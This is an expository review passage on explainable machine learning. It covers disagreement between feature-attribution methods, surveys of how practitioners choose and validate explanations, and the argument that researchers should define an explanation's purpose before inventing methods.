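In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, meaning that the top features, their order or their signs differed. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

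All but one of the data scientists said that the sizes of attributions from different methods are not directly comparable. Completeness is supposed to give these sizes a meaning, but they compared explanations mainly by features, order and signs, which completeness does not determine.

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between six methods. On a neural network that predicts reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. IG agreed closely with gradient times input, and the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. They differ in whether the method multiplies by the input, not in whether it is complete. On news articles, IG's rankings were closer to those of the incomplete gradient methods than to those of KernelSHAP, which satisfies the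 same axioms.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for the reoffending model and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory, stability or publication date. One participant called IG more rigorous than SmoothGrad "based on the paper and axioms", so axioms influence some choices.

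In another third of the reasons, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition better. This is a dangerous rule for an overseer because an explanation that reveals a fault is often surprising. Someone who applied it to the horse classifier might have trusted a map that highlighted the horse over one that highlighted the copyright tag.

Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matches the model. Krishna and colleagues' figure of 86% for people who use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do therefore represents only 12 of these 14 people.

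*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that the methods agree. This spares the overseer a difficult choice between them, but it changes the model, and the methods could still agree on a wrong answer.

### How people choose and check methods

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had used methods for explaining models after training. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. Respondents could give more than one answer to each question.

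| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you choose this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
| How did you check the explanations? | Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| | Ran sanity checks | 38.2% |
| | Used a quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| | Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| | Did not check, but they matched expectations | 14.7% |
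| What difficulties did you have? | Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| | Did not know which method to choose | 23.5% |

The survey does not show how much axioms matter to these users, because "rigorous research and testing" could mean a proof, an experiment or both. The sample is also small and mostly academic, with 24 respondents from universities and six from industry. Even if the respondents had been chosen at random, the 44.1% who did not know how to check quality could represent anywhere from about 30% to 60% of all users.

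About three quarters of the respondents said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to take part, and that people sometimes like explanations they misunderstand. Without a reliable check, a user may also be unable to tell a helpful explanation from one that only sounds plausible.

Researchers often skip the check too. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 11% included a user study. The answers cover only what the papers claimed, and they matched the researchers' own judgments in 22 of the 25 cases checked by hand.

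This 11% is far above the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found in the wider literature. Part of the gap may come from the choice of papers, but their figure is probably also too low. They read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", and their search terms did not include "user study". They point out that even ten times as many studies would bring the share to only 7%. The 128 studies they found varied in quality. Thirteen did not report the number of participants, and some asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable.

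### The case for defining the purpose first

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve. They want each paper to state what it explains, to whom and for what purpose, and then to test whether the explanation serves that purpose. They hold up the counterfactual explanation as an example to follow. Its goal, finding the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision, is precise enough for others to test and criticise.

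They apply the same reasoning to completeness, which they define more broadly than the axiom does, as whether an explanation covers enough of the model's behaviour for its intended use. For example, a heat map may correctly highlight a lesion in a mammogram but be of little use to a radiologist who has already seen the lesion and needs to decide what to do next. They would treat properties such as stability as hypotheses, and score methods on them only after showing that these properties predict how well people do a particular task. The same test would suit the axioms. Their checklist for new papers includes "axiomatic claims with no evidence" as a pitfall.

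Some critics think that many current methods are too flawed to build foundations on. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations can be clear goals and tests for future methods, rather than theorems about existing ones. Other critics think that inventing methods brings useful results sooner. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that shared principles reduce the effort wasted on dead ends in the long run. This is plausible but hard to prove, and the horse and X-ray cases show that existing methods can already be useful when researchers follow them up with experiments.

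The last objection is that deep learning also succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues respond that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, since predictions on shared benchmarks kept improving, while explainability has no such measure. This reply is good for the field as a whole but weaker for oversight, because tests with planted triggers and auditing games such as AuditBench now measure whether a tool helps find a particular kind of fault. Researchers can therefore improve tools for those tasks without first agreeing on what an explanation is.
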